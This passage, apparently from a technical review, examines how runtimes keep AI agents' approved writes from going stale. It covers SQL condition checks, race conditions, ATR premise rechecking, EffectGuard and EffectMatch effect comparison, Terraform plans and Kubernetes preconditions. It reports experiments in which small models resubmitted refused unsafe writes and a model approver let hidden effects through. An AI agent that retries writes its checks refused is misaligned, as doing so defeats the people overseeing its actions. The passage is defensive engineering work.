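Two other defects had the same effect as leaving out the policy clause. In one, the condition used an outdated copy of the policy. In the other, the program looked up the current policy in a separate step before the write, and every policy change happened between the two steps. The policy clause has to be in the statement that makes the change, even if all the other conditions are already there.

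These defects are hard to find because none of them caused a false block, and the writes that should have failed look like successes. Errors in a version check are easier to notice, since most of them are refusals that somebody complains about. Teams could look for missing clauses as in the experiment, by making each invalidating change they can think of in a test database and confirming that the write fails.

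### Facts outside the row

That method still finds only the changes somebody has thought of. Zheng and colleagues therefore added five hazards in which the declared condition did not cover the decisive fact. All five passed the condition check, and two also passed every other check.

A condition on the lamp's row and the row's version number both fail to detect a new minimum-price contract in another table, but the global counter detects it. The counter can't detect a change that happens without a write it records, such as a manager withdrawing the permission in another system or an approval expiring at noon. If the database has the expiry time, the condition can compare it with the current time, but the database can't test a permission it doesn't hold.

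A fact in another table is easier to deal with. Zheng and colleagues repaired a cross-table failure by extending the check to the other table. For the shop, the extended condition would look like this:

```
UPDATE products
SET price = 45, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 123
  AND price = 50
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM contracts
    WHERE product_id = 123 AND minimum_price > 45
  );
```

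If a colleague has stored a contract with a minimum price of 48 before the update starts, the statement changes nothing. But it can miss a contract that someone is storing at the same moment:

1. The colleague's program inserts the contract but has not yet committed it.
2. The runtime's update starts. It can see only committed data, so it finds no contract and sets the price to 45.
3. The colleague's program commits the contract.

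The lamp now costs 45, but a contract requires a price of at least 48. PostgreSQL rechecks the `WHERE` clause only when two updates conflict on the same row, which doesn't help here because the contract is a new row in a different table. For this kind of reason, PostgreSQL's documentation describes Read Committed as unsuitable for commands with complex search conditions.

Switching both programs to SERIALIZABLE may not help either. Running the price cut first and the contract second would give the same result, so PostgreSQL does not need to abort either one. If the contract program also read the lamp's price to check that the contract allowed it, neither order of the two transactions could produce that result, and PostgreSQL would abort one of them.

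One dependable solution is for the contract program to raise the version in the lamp's row in the same transaction that stores the contract. Both programs then write to that row, and a runtime that checks the version gets `UPDATE 0` if the contract program has already raised it. Another solution is for both programs to lock the lamp's row with `FOR UPDATE` before doing anything else. The runtime must then run its conditional update as a separate statement after it gets the lock, because in Read Committed each statement sees only what others had committed when it began. Both solutions require changes to the contract program, which may belong to another team.

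### What the refusal notice contains

Zheng and colleagues tested how often the four small models try again after a refusal when they shouldn't. They used 1,839 proposals that a check had correctly refused, with different versions of the notice.

| Notice to the model | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| Version conflict, with a fresh read from a replica | 48.2% |
| Version conflict, with a fresh read from the main database | about 27% |
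| A safety condition failed, without naming it | 5.2% |
| A safety condition failed, naming the clause | 1.6% |

The worst results came when an earlier attempt had succeeded but its effect was not yet visible on the replica, a copy of the database that may lag behind the original. After a version conflict, the model checked the replica, saw no effect, and resubmitted the write 81.9% of the time. When the notice named the failed clause, the rate was 1.9%.

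Most of the improvement came from telling the model that a condition had failed. Naming the failed clause reduced unsafe retries by a further 5.0 percentage points for Gemma and 8.8 for Llama, and made no difference for Phi or Qwen. Llama improved the most overall, with its unsafe retry rate falling by about 92 points between the vaguest notice and the most specific one, which means it had been resubmitting nearly everything when given the vaguest notice.

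The comparison somewhat favours the condition check. Every proposal in this experiment was correctly refused, so a model that always gave up would have scored perfectly. After a version conflict, giving up is often wrong, because the conflicting change may only have been an audit note. The model has to work out whether the conflict matters, and small models did that badly even with accurate data. After a failed condition, the runtime has already determined that the write was unsafe, and the model only has to accept that result.

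Naming the clause takes some extra work in SQL, since `UPDATE 0` doesn't indicate which part of the condition was false. The runtime can ask afterwards:

```
SELECT price = 50 AS price_unchanged,
       (minimum_price IS NULL OR minimum_price <= 45) AS minimum_ok
FROM products WHERE id = 123;
```

The answer describes the row a moment after the refusal, and the row may have changed again by then. If the answer shows that every clause is now true, the runtime can retry the original conditional update. If it shows a price of 40, the runtime can report that price to the agent and the approver.

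Even at 1.6%, a notice is not a substitute for the check, so any retry still has to carry the original condition.

No people approved anything in these experiments. The "approval" in the snapshot example is a database field that a program can test in a fraction of a millisecond, and the models wrote at most seconds after reading. A person who approves a write on a screen rarely lists the facts behind the decision, so someone else has to turn it into clauses the runtime can check.

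## A refund waiting for approval: deciding which changes matter

An agent looks up an order worth £80. The goods arrived, they were defective, and nobody has refunded them. The agent may refund up to £100, so it proposes a refund of £80 and waits for approval. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use this example to explain ATR, a prototype that checks whether a change during the wait affects the reasons for an action. They consider five possible changes:

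| Change during the wait | Effect on the reasons for the refund | ATR's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh: update the name and go ahead |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep: go ahead |
| Someone corrects the record, and the goods were not defective | The refund has lost its grounds | Replan: the agent must think again |
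| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | £80 is over the limit | Block |
| Another worker pays the refund | A second payment would be a duplicate | Block |

Each change raises a version number that ATR has recorded, so a version check covering all these records would refuse the refund in all five cases. The first two refusals would be false blocks.

### How ATR checks a pending refund

ATR stores the facts the agent read, with their version tokens. It also stores a list of conditions that must stay true, which Lyu and colleagues call premises. The refund has five premises: the order was delivered, a defect exists, nobody has issued a refund, £80 does not exceed the current limit, and the agent has authority to make refunds. Each premise is a small piece of code that ATR can run again. The model's written reasoning doesn't count as a premise because a program can't retest it.

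Developers also decide in advance whether a failed premise leads to "replan" or "block". "Replan" means the refund is no longer justified but the task may still be possible, perhaps by offering the customer something else. "Block" is for failures of authority, safety or policy, and for actions that nobody can undo. If several premises fail, the more severe outcome applies. The choice between the two is partly a matter of taste, since an agent whose limit has fallen to £50 could also replan by asking a manager with a higher limit. Either outcome should end the existing approval.

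The check works as follows:

1. If a system reports a change during the wait, ATR looks up which pending actions depend on the changed fact and retests their premises. This can spare a person from reviewing a refund that is already impossible.
2. Just before the write, ATR reads all the required facts again, whether or not it received any reports, and retests the premises affected by changes.
3. If the outcome allows the refund, ATR sends it with the version token from that last read. The target makes the change only if the token still matches.
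4. If the target refuses, ATR returns to step 2.

ATR can safely use the new token because it has checked the values that came with it, as in the Google Docs procedure for resending an edit. Checking the premises accounts for changes made during the half-hour wait, so the version check only has to detect changes made between steps 2 and 3. That interval is so short that a harmless change is unlikely to block the write.

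### Five assumptions

Lyu and colleagues prove that a refund can't go through ATR while a blocking premise is false, if the target checks the facts behind that premise and five assumptions hold:

1. ATR has recorded a link to the refund from every fact that could affect it.
2. The code for each premise gives the right answer.
3. A fact's version token changes whenever a change to the fact could affect a premise.
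4. The token sent with the write came from the same read as the values that ATR tested.
5. The target compares all the required tokens and makes the change in one step.

Careful engineering can satisfy the last three. The first two also require someone who knows the business well enough to say what a refund depends on, and the proof doesn't cover a premise that nobody wrote down.

The fifth assumption is a problem if the refund limit is stored in a different system from the order. Lyu and colleagues tested this by changing the refund policy after ATR's check but before the write, which put the refund over the limit. When the target compared only the order's version, all 100 refunds went through. When it also compared the policy's version in the same step, it refused all 100. This was one scripted sequence repeated 100 times, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often such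 a policy change would happen between the check and the write.

If the target can't check the policy's token, ATR by default blocks any action that depends on the policy for authority or safety. A shop that keeps its refund limits in a separate system would then be unable to issue refunds until its developers moved the limit into the order database, found a way to reserve it during the write, or explicitly accepted the risk.

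### ATR's test results

The main evaluation covered three tasks, refunds, cloud server repairs and purchasing, and tested five changes in each. In each task, two changes were harmless and three removed the grounds for the action. Lyu and colleagues ran the 15 cases 210,000 times in total.

| Method | Invalid actions released, of 126,000 | Valid actions replanned, of 84,000 | Median time per check |
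|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 126,000 | 0 | – |
| Replan after any version change | 0 | 84,000 | – |
| Retest every premise | 0 | 0 | 39.9 microseconds |
| ATR | 0 | 0 | 10.8 microseconds |

The size of the experiment adds little evidence, because repeating a case with fixed rules gives the same answer every time. Lyu and colleagues judged the outcomes by the same business rules they used to define the cases, so the results show that ATR applies its rules correctly, but not whether developers would write the right rules for a real shop. The experiment didn't involve a language model or human approval.

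ATR was also no more accurate than retesting every premise. It was faster, and its advantage grows with the number of recorded facts. With 4,093 reads on record, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and the full retest took 2.6 milliseconds. That difference could matter to a service watching thousands of pending actions, but it is negligible for a refund that has already waited half an hour.

Selective checking can also fail when the link between a fact and an action is missing. Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the only link between the decisive fact and the action in 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe trials, with 35,000 trials at each rate. ATR then allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions, so practically every missing link led to an unsafe action being allowed. Retesting every premise just before the write should avoid this because it doesn't depend on the links, and it is probably the better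 choice for a single approval.

### How many approvals a version check costs

Suppose changes to a record arrive at random at an average rate *r*, and an approval takes time *t* from the moment the screen loads to the write. As with the price edits in the shop, the chance that nothing changes in that time is

*p* = e^(−*rt*).

With a version check, this is the chance that the approval survives. If it doesn't, the person starts again from a fresh screen, and the new attempt has the same chance of success. The expected number of approvals is therefore

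1/*p* = e^(*rt*).

With two changes an hour and a 30-minute wait, *rt* = 1. Under a version check, the approval is still valid 37% of the time, and the person has to approve the refund 2.7 times on average. If only one change in ten matters, and a condition check responds only to those, *rt* falls to 0.1. The approval is then still valid 90% of the time, and the person has to approve the refund 1.1 times on average. About 85% of the version check's refusals are false blocks, meaning that nothing that matters had changed.

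The difference grows quickly with the length of the wait:

| Wait | Version check: survival | Version check: approvals | Condition check: survival | Condition check: approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 85% | 1.2 | 98% | 1.02 |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 2.7 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 2 hours | 2% | 55 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | almost 0 | 8.9 million | 20% | 5 |

A version check alone is unworkable for a busy record and a two-hour wait, because nobody would approve the same refund 55 times. With a five-minute wait, the check adds little work, and writing conditions may not be worth the effort.

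The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, that each has the same chance of mattering, that every attempt takes the same time, and that the person always approves again. It also assumes the version token covers exactly the changes counted in *r* and the condition check is always correct. Real waits vary, which somewhat reduces the number of approvals needed because some attempts finish before a change arrives. If waits follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 minutes, the version check needs 2 approvals on average instead of 2.7. People may also decide faster the second time because they already know the case.

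Telling the person about a change at once saves time but doesn't reduce the number of approvals needed. If the runtime discovers each conflict only after the full 30 minutes, the refund takes 82 minutes on average. If it restarts the approval as soon as the record changes, the average wait is (e^(*rt*) − 1)/*r*, or 52 minutes.

Repeated requests may also make people less careful when approving, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". A person who has approved the same refund twice, and found both times that only a note had changed, may not look closely the third time. If the version check refused the third attempt because of a duplicate payment, the person might approve the refund anyway.

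### How quickly automated approvals expire

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals went out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. A fixed rule approved an action if a measured quantity was within a limit, such as packet loss of at most 10%. Shraga and colleagues then applied the same rule to the same action in the state eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals no longer held, depending on the system.

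These figures show that the steady rate in the formula is sometimes wrong. In the self-healing marketplace, the rule's verdict had changed on 16.5% of proposals after one step and 32.7% after eight, so faster approval would help there. In the sensor network, it had already changed on about 48% after one step, and that share hardly rose afterwards, possibly because the measurements kept crossing the limit in both directions. If so, deciding faster would help little unless the decision took less than a step, and an action that fails the check now might pass a moment later. A simulator step has no fixed length in clock time, and no people approved anything, so the figures don't predict what would happen to a refund in half an hour.

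Shraga and colleagues also tested a rule that gives each approval its own expiry time. It divides the distance to the limit by the average size of recent changes, and caps the result. If packet loss is 4%, the limit is 10%, and the figure has been moving by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps. If an action would take eight steps to arrive, the system uses a fallback instead, such as keeping the last safe setting. With this rule, 0 to 1.8% of approvals expired before use. Shraga and colleagues compared average performance with and without the rule only in the sensor network. The rule made no difference there, while a fixed deadline for all approvals made performance clearly worse.

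An expiry time of this kind suits quantities that drift. But a refund limit may stay at £100 for a year and then drop to £50 in one edit, and its past values can't be used to predict the drop. *Approved Too Late* makes the general recommendation that an approval should record the state and action it covers, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and what to do if the approval expires. This applies to both kinds of value.

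### Unchanged inputs or a still-valid action

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose two standards for deciding whether an agent's write can go ahead. The strict one, Cognitive Serializability, requires every value the agent saw, whether in a database record, document, policy or permission, to be unchanged when the write takes effect. The weaker one allows changes if a rule fixed in advance accepts the same write under the current values and policy. If the refund limit falls from £100 to £90 after the agent reads it, the refund fails the strict standard but can pass the weaker one.

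He and Yu tested both standards with simulated purchasing agents. When inputs changed in 20% of transactions, the strict standard allowed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker one allowed 92.8%. The weaker standard therefore allowed almost two thirds of the transactions that the strict one blocked.

Under the weaker standard, the system has to test all the current values together. Take an order of 60, existing commitments of 20 and a spending cap of 100. If commitments rise to 35, the total is 95 and the order still fits. If the cap falls to 85 instead, the total is 80 and the order also fits. If both happen, the total of 95 is over the cap of 85. A program that tested each new value against the old version of the other would wrongly approve the order. This is why He and Yu require the system to keep all the values unchanged from the check until the write is stored.

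One of He and Yu's tests shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. In that test, commitments rise to 45 and the cap falls to 80. They report as a success that the weaker standard admitted the order of 60 because 60 + 45 ≤ 80. But 60 + 45 is 105, which is over the cap, and elsewhere they correctly call the same combination invalid. Either they misreported the test or the rule admitted an invalid order, which casts doubt on their statement that the weaker standard admitted nothing invalid.

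*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard between these two. When any fact used in the decision changes, the system cancels the permission and applies the rules again. It ignores other changes. Putting the old value back doesn't restore the permission. If the refund limit falls to £50 and returns to £100, an £80 refund passes ATR's final check, but this system requires a new decision. That guards against the ABA problem, though some of the repeated decisions are unnecessary.

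Bhadane and colleagues compared this rule with one that reacts to any change in the case. In five scripted cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, reacting to every change caused 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five permissions needlessly. Tracking only the relevant facts caused neither problem. In a separate set of 42 cases, both rules found all 15 outdated approvals. Compared with never rechecking, tracking relevant facts reduced harmful effects from 15 to 1, but the number of proposals sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43, because even a selective check creates work for people when the changes it finds are real. Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the cases and the list of relevant facts, so the comparison doesn't test how hard it is to find those facts.

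### Who writes the conditions

In the 1990s, programmers at Xerox faced a similar choice with Bayou, a storage system for portable computers that were often offline. *Managing Update Conflicts in Bayou, a Weakly Connected Replicated Storage System*, by Terry, Theimer and colleagues, describes giving each write its own "dependency check". The application supplied a database query and the result it expected, and Bayou treated a different result as a conflict, as described in the related patent *Application-specific conflict detection for weakly consistent replicated databases*. The application's programmers had to know which query to use, and ATR relies on its developers in the same way.

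A language model could propose the conditions instead. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agents that act on remembered facts, such as a customer's address. The system combined a model's suggestions with rules taken from the tools' definitions. It found every critical fact when the tools were familiar, and 92% to 96% when the tools, data formats or wording were new. In the unfamiliar cases, 8% to 15% of the proposed actions ended in harm.

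The harm rate is about twice the share of missed facts because each action depended on roughly two critical facts. The percentages are consistent with every missed fact letting one harmful action through. Later stages could remove irrelevant suggestions but couldn't add missing facts. A model's list is therefore a useful first draft for a developer to check before relying on it for payments.

If the model judged each change as it happened, no list of dependencies would be needed. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) gave three old open models, each with at most eight billion parameters, a set of prepared actions, the facts each action depended on, and news of changes. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have withdrawn. Current models would probably do much better, but a fixed rule can apply a list of dependencies without error, so there is little reason to give a model that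 part of the job.

An advantage of a version check is that nobody has to predict which facts will matter. In the refund example, ATR treats the customer's name as presentation. But an approver who knows the customer might see a name change just before a payment as a sign that someone else has taken over the account. A version check on the customer's record would stop the refund and let the approver look again, whereas ATR would update the name and pay.

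But this advantage covers only records that the version token covers. Perhaps the approver agreed because a supplier had promised by phone to reimburse the shop. If the supplier withdraws the promise, no version number changes and no recorded premise becomes false. The approval screen could reduce this problem by listing the conditions beside the button and letting the approver add to them. The approver would then see that the name isn't on the list and could add it, along with the supplier's promise as a fact for someone to confirm before payment. None of these studies tested whether people would add conditions this way.

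In *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a thread on the forum for the workflow software Temporal, engineers recommended declaring which facts are material to each action. A developer can instead list the changes that don't matter, such as audit notes and the time someone last viewed the order, and let every other change cancel the approval. Forgetting an entry then leads to an extra approval rather than an unsafe payment.

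An incomplete list of harmless changes can still be useful. In the half-hour example, nine changes in ten are harmless. If the list covers six of those nine, four changes in ten still cancel the approval. The approval then survives 67% of the time and takes 1.5 attempts on average, compared with 2.7 for a plain version check.

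## Approving the effect: EffectGuard and EffectMatch

ATR retests the reasons for an action. The runtime can instead compare what the action will change with what the person agreed to change. This comparison matters most when a call doesn't name its targets.

Suppose a shop's agent proposes `delete_accounts(status="inactive")`, where an account is inactive if its owner hasn't logged in for a year. When a person approves the call, it matches the accounts of Ana, Ben and Chloe. By the time the runtime makes the call, Dev's account has also become inactive. The text of the call hasn't changed, so a runtime that compares only the text deletes all four accounts.

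A version check on the three original accounts would miss this, because nobody has edited them. Even a version number for the whole table could miss it, since Dev's account may have become inactive just because a year had passed since the last login.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, calls this kind of failure "stale consent". It can also happen when a mailing list gains an outside member, when "the latest price list" comes to refer to a different file, or when a call leaves out an amount and the default changes.

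### How EffectGuard compares effects

Only the abstract of the paper seems to be public. It outlines a runtime program, EffectGuard, that works in three steps:

1. It does a dry run, which works out what the action would change without changing anything.
2. The person approves the result, such as "delete the accounts of Ana, Ben and Chloe".
3. Just before the action runs, EffectGuard checks that the effect it is about to have falls within the approved one.

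For a deletion, the last step amounts to checking that

*E*ₙₒw ⊆ *E*ₐₚₚᵣₒᵥₑd,

that is, every account the call would now delete is on the approved list.

| What happens after the approval | Accounts the call now matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Allowed |
| Ben logs in | Ana, Chloe | Allowed |
| Dev's account becomes inactive | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | Refused |
| Both | Ana, Chloe, Dev | Refused |

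In the last row, the call still matches three accounts, so a screen showing only "delete 3 accounts" would not have recorded enough to detect the change.

The experiments used 1,377 valid proposals from language models, in four simulated settings with four API designs. Approving a tool, a whole session or a call's exact arguments led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of proposals (about 107), while EffectGuard allowed none. The 7.8% depends on the changes and API designs in the experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

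Snapshot locking, which ties an approval to the state at the time, also prevented every unsafe write. But it caused false blocks when the effect had not broadened. For example, it would block the write if Ben logged in. The abstract doesn't give snapshot locking's false-block rate. EffectGuard's was 0.0%, as expected if "harmless" means that the effect has not broadened, because EffectGuard tests for that condition.

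Another method replaced vague arguments with specific ones before approval, for example replacing "inactive" with three account numbers. It worked well where it applied, but it applied in only 49.0% of cases. It also allowed unsafe effects when a call depended on a default value or a pointer that could move.

### A fixed list with a condition

APIs that accept descriptions such as "inactive" gave stale consent far more opportunities than APIs that require specific targets. A developer might therefore let the agent delete accounts only by number. This keeps Dev's account safe, but if Ben logs in after the approval, the call still deletes Ben's account. In a database, the write can include both the approved list and the original condition:

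```
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id IN (101, 102, 103)
  AND last_login < now() - interval '1 year';
```

This deletes an account only if the person approved it and it is still inactive. The check is also part of the write. EffectGuard checks "immediately before execution". If that check is a separate step from the write, another account can become inactive between the two.

The condition still has the weaknesses of any condition check. For example, a clause that excludes accounts with open orders from a deletion can miss an order that another program is storing at that moment. Zheng and colleagues found this problem with a similar deletion.

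The combined statement also avoids many refusals. Suppose that on average five accounts become inactive each day and the owners of two inactive accounts log in, at random times. During an eight-hour wait, the chance that at least one account joins the inactive set is 1 − e^(−5/3), or about 81%. EffectGuard would refuse the deletion in all of those cases, and a check that refused after any change to the set would block about 90% of all deletions. The combined statement would delete the approved accounts that were still inactive and leave the newly inactive ones for next time.

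Refusing is better when the growth suggests a problem. If a fault in the login records made 10,000 more accounts look inactive, the person would probably want to know before the runtime deleted even the first three. A runtime could use the combined statement for small changes and ask again if the set had grown a lot.

### Dry runs that are out of date or incomplete

Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up servers and other infrastructure, has an everyday version of this procedure. It saves its proposed changes as a plan, which a person can review. A second command then instructs it "to perform exactly these actions".

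Some values are missing from the plan. When Terraform plans to create a server, it lists the server's ID as "known after apply", because the cloud provider assigns the ID only once the server exists. So a person can approve creating the server, but not a particular ID.

Each plan also records the version of Terraform's state it came from. In the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, apparentlymart explains that the state has a serial number, which rises with each new snapshot, and a lineage, which stays the same throughout a series of snapshots. Both must match exactly when someone applies the plan. If the serial number differs, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

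This is a version check on Terraform's record, not on the servers. If a colleague changes a server directly through the cloud provider's website, Terraform doesn't create a new snapshot, so the serial number stays the same and the saved plan passes the check.

A dry run can also list changes that the real run does not make. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes, only one of which Terraform made during the apply. Terraform had to reread some data during the apply, so it had marked everything that depended on that data as a possible change. The data had not changed. A check that the effect falls within the approved one would accept this result, but a check for an exact match would refuse it.

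Many services have no dry run. For these, the runtime can try to predict the effect by reading the data, but its prediction won't include anything the service does on its own, such as charging a fee.

### When a smaller effect is not acceptable

If a person approves deleting three accounts, deleting only two is usually harmless. But if they approve moving £80 from one account to another, a write that only takes the £80 out falls within the approved effect and leaves the money missing. Similarly, a message meant for a customer and a lawyer may be worse than no message if it reaches only the customer. When changes belong together, the runtime has to require all of them or none.

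An action can also lose its justification while its effect stays the same, as when a refund limit falls below the approved amount. A smaller amount can also lack approval. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a $73 refund that becomes $50. The new amount is still under the limit, but the agent can refund it only if its permission explicitly allows smaller amounts.

*VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) tests a system that records both the approved objects and the evidence behind the approval. If a later action requires the original evidence, the system rechecks it for all the approved objects, even if the action covers only some of them. Suppose a person approves a purchase because the supplier has a valid certificate. The company then moves its certificates to a new table, but the old query still reads the retired table and finds the same purchase. The system would block the purchase because the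 approval relied on evidence from the retired table.

In 40 test cases, the query returned the same objects before and after the change, but VirtualSet blocked 18 of the approvals. A check on the set of objects alone would have allowed all 40. Some of the 18 could be false blocks in practice, for example if the new table contains the same certificates. The rules for each action therefore must specify whether the action requires the original evidence or only requires that the objects still qualify.

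### EffectMatch: looking at the changes before they become permanent

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes EffectMatch, which runs the real operation and then decides whether to keep the result. In the paper's main example, the approval covers one change to invoice 4711, from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger also adds a notification whenever someone updates an invoice, and nobody approved the notification.

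On PostgreSQL, EffectMatch proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the approval is for the current state of the task and that nobody has used it before. If someone has blocklisted the vendor since the approval, it refuses.
2. It checks every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. Each route must be one that it can either observe or block.
3. It opens a transaction, locks the tables it is watching and runs the update. The trigger adds the notification inside the same transaction.
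4. It collects a record of every write to those tables and compares the list with the approved changes.
5. If they match, it repeats its checks and commits the transaction. Otherwise, it rolls everything back.

The approved changes and the actual ones are

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification for 4711}.

They differ, so EffectMatch rolls back both writes, which leaves the invoice pending and removes the notification. EffectMatch also stores the refusal so that other programs don't reconcile the invoice as if it were paid.

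Checks on the invoice before the update would pass because the invoice is still pending and its version number hasn't changed. The SQL command doesn't mention notifications. A dry run that ran the triggers in a transaction and then rolled the transaction back could reveal the extra write, but a colleague might add the trigger after the dry run. EffectMatch avoids this gap by inspecting the same transaction it later commits.

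EffectMatch also refuses a result that lacks part of the approved change. For example, an approval might cover deleting the accounts of Ana, Ben and Chloe. If Ben then logged in and his account no longer qualified for deletion, EffectGuard would still allow the other two deletions, but EffectMatch would refuse them. EffectMatch therefore suits transfers and other changes that belong together, but is likely to cause false blocks in clean-up jobs.

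Someone has to state the exact result in advance. In one test, a customer wanted to cancel the part of an order that had not yet shipped. The approval specified that the phone case would become "cancelled", that 35 would be refunded to the original payment methods, and that the delivered phone would stay as it was. EffectMatch rejected a refund of 36. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for these results by hand. Even a benchmark task could be ambiguous. In one database task, the detailed instructions implied nine employees, but the last sentence specified ten.

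### EffectMatch's tests

In three PostgreSQL tasks, Zhang and colleagues added triggers that made an extra write, removed a row or altered a value. A checker that examined the SQL commands allowed all 27 faulty runs, because the commands were unchanged. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and committed all nine correct runs.

The tests also covered twelve tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, each run three times with each kind of fault. One comparison method cancelled a task if any tool reported an error.

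| Test | No check | Cancel after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct results saved | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Missing write: wrong results saved | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Repeated write: wrong results saved | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Altered value: wrong results saved | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Extra change: wrong results saved | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

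In 27 of the 36 runs, the final result was still correct despite a repeated write. EffectMatch saved all 27, while cancelling after an error wrongly blocked 12 of them. In a larger comparison of 206 tasks, EffectMatch saved all 618 correct results, while cancelling after an error lost 21 because the agent had hit an error and recovered.

These numbers are less impressive than they look because, as in ATR's tests, the repetitions add little, and a program that has the exact right answer and a complete list of changes should detect any difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction, given the same information, could also have rejected the extra write. The tests do show that EffectMatch collected that information correctly, including writes that no command mentioned.

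In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of operations. Only one operation in each pair had a hidden effect, but everything visible before execution was identical, including the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, allowed 8 of the descriptions and stopped 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and blocked 30 harmless operations. Any approver with the same information faces this trade-off, so a better approver isn't enough. Comparing the results after execution distinguished the two operations in all 38 pairs.

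Zhang and colleagues also had live agents carry out six of the twelve business tasks in 108 runs, half of which used EffectMatch. The agents always produced the correct result, so these runs didn't test whether EffectMatch catches an agent's mistakes. In three runs, EffectMatch didn't save a correct result because the agent didn't call the tool that finished the task. This problem went away when the runtime finished the task automatically.

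### The cost of an open transaction

EffectMatch added a median of about one millisecond in the simulated business tasks. In PostgreSQL, checking the routes for lasting changes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Both delays are too small to matter when a person has already spent minutes deciding.

The locks may matter more. In the PostgreSQL tasks, EffectMatch watched 11 to 13 tables and locked them before reading their starting contents. Other programs have to wait to write to those tables, even if they are updating unrelated invoices. The locks last only for a short transaction, but a busy shop could notice the delays if agents made hundreds of writes a minute.

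For the same reason, the runtime can't hold the transaction open while a person reviews an unexpected change. It has to roll back, then show the person the notification and ask whether to approve both changes. If the person agrees, the runtime reruns the update. The second notification may get a different ID, because PostgreSQL doesn't reuse a sequence number after a rollback. An exact comparison therefore has to ignore database-generated IDs, as Zhang and colleagues did for new items in shopping carts.

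A crash can also leave a correct write in doubt. In 90 tests, the program stopped after saving the right result but before recording its decision, and the follow-up work stayed blocked every time. This prevents other programs from relying on an unchecked result, but someone has to investigate and release the work.

### Messages already sent

Rolling back a transaction undoes its changes to the database, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. If the trigger sent an email directly instead of adding a notification to a table, the customer could read that the invoice was paid while the database still listed it as pending. EffectMatch tries to prevent this by refusing to start if the operation can reach an outside service that EffectMatch can't observe or block.

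A developer can instead use a transactional outbox, one of the established techniques that Wang draws on. The transaction stores the message in a table, and a separate program sends it after the commit. If EffectMatch rejects the changes, the rollback removes the message before the program can send it. If the transaction commits, the message may still wait in the outbox, and the recipient's address or the reason for writing may change before it goes out. The comparison at commit doesn't detect those later changes.

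Some outside services provide no way to prepare a change and commit it later. With these services, EffectMatch can restrict the request and read the result afterwards. In tests with GitHub issues, it detected all 40 cases in which a title differed from the approved one and blocked the follow-up work, but the changed titles stayed in place. If the reply to a payment request is lost, EffectMatch records the outcome as uncertain and doesn't automatically resend the request, because the first payment may have gone through.

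## Kubernetes: when a write depends on other objects

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. People and programs edit stored objects that describe the cluster's intended state, and background programs called controllers adjust the cluster to match.

A deployment is an object that records which version of a program to run and how many copies. Every object has a `resourceVersion`, a string that the server changes whenever anyone modifies the object. It works much like an ETag, except that the server rejects an outdated write with a 409 Conflict, where plain HTTP would use 412.

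The Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36 shows that not every request carries this check:

| Request | What the server can check | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Update (PUT), which replaces the object | `resourceVersion` | If the client includes it |
| Patch, which changes some fields | `resourceVersion`, or values the client names | If the client adds a condition |
| Delete | `resourceVersion` or `uid` | If the client adds a precondition |
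| Server-side apply | Who manages each field | Always, unless the client forces the change |

An update usually includes the version because the client sends back the object it read, and the version is a field of that object. A patch contains only the changes, so it is easy to send one without any check.

The `uid` in a delete request, described in Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions*, is the random identifier each object gets at creation. If a colleague deletes a deployment and creates another with the same name while an approval is pending, the original `uid` stops the runtime from deleting the new one.

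A patch in the JSON Patch format can include a condition check. Suppose a person approves running six copies of the shop's `orders` program instead of three:

```
[
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/spec/replicas", "value": 3},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/spec/replicas", "value": 6}
]
```

This patch fails if someone has changed the number of copies, but not if someone has edited a label. This is useful in Kubernetes because controllers and people often write to the same objects, so a version check would block many patches because of unrelated changes.

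After a long wait, the runtime may also be unable to find out from the server what has changed, because clusters typically keep the history of changes for only five minutes. The runtime therefore needs to keep its own copy of the object the person reviewed or subscribe to the object's changes when the approval screen loads. A dry run could supply the contents of that screen, but the `resourceVersion` in its response is unreliable, so the version token has to come from an ordinary read.

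### Ownership field by field

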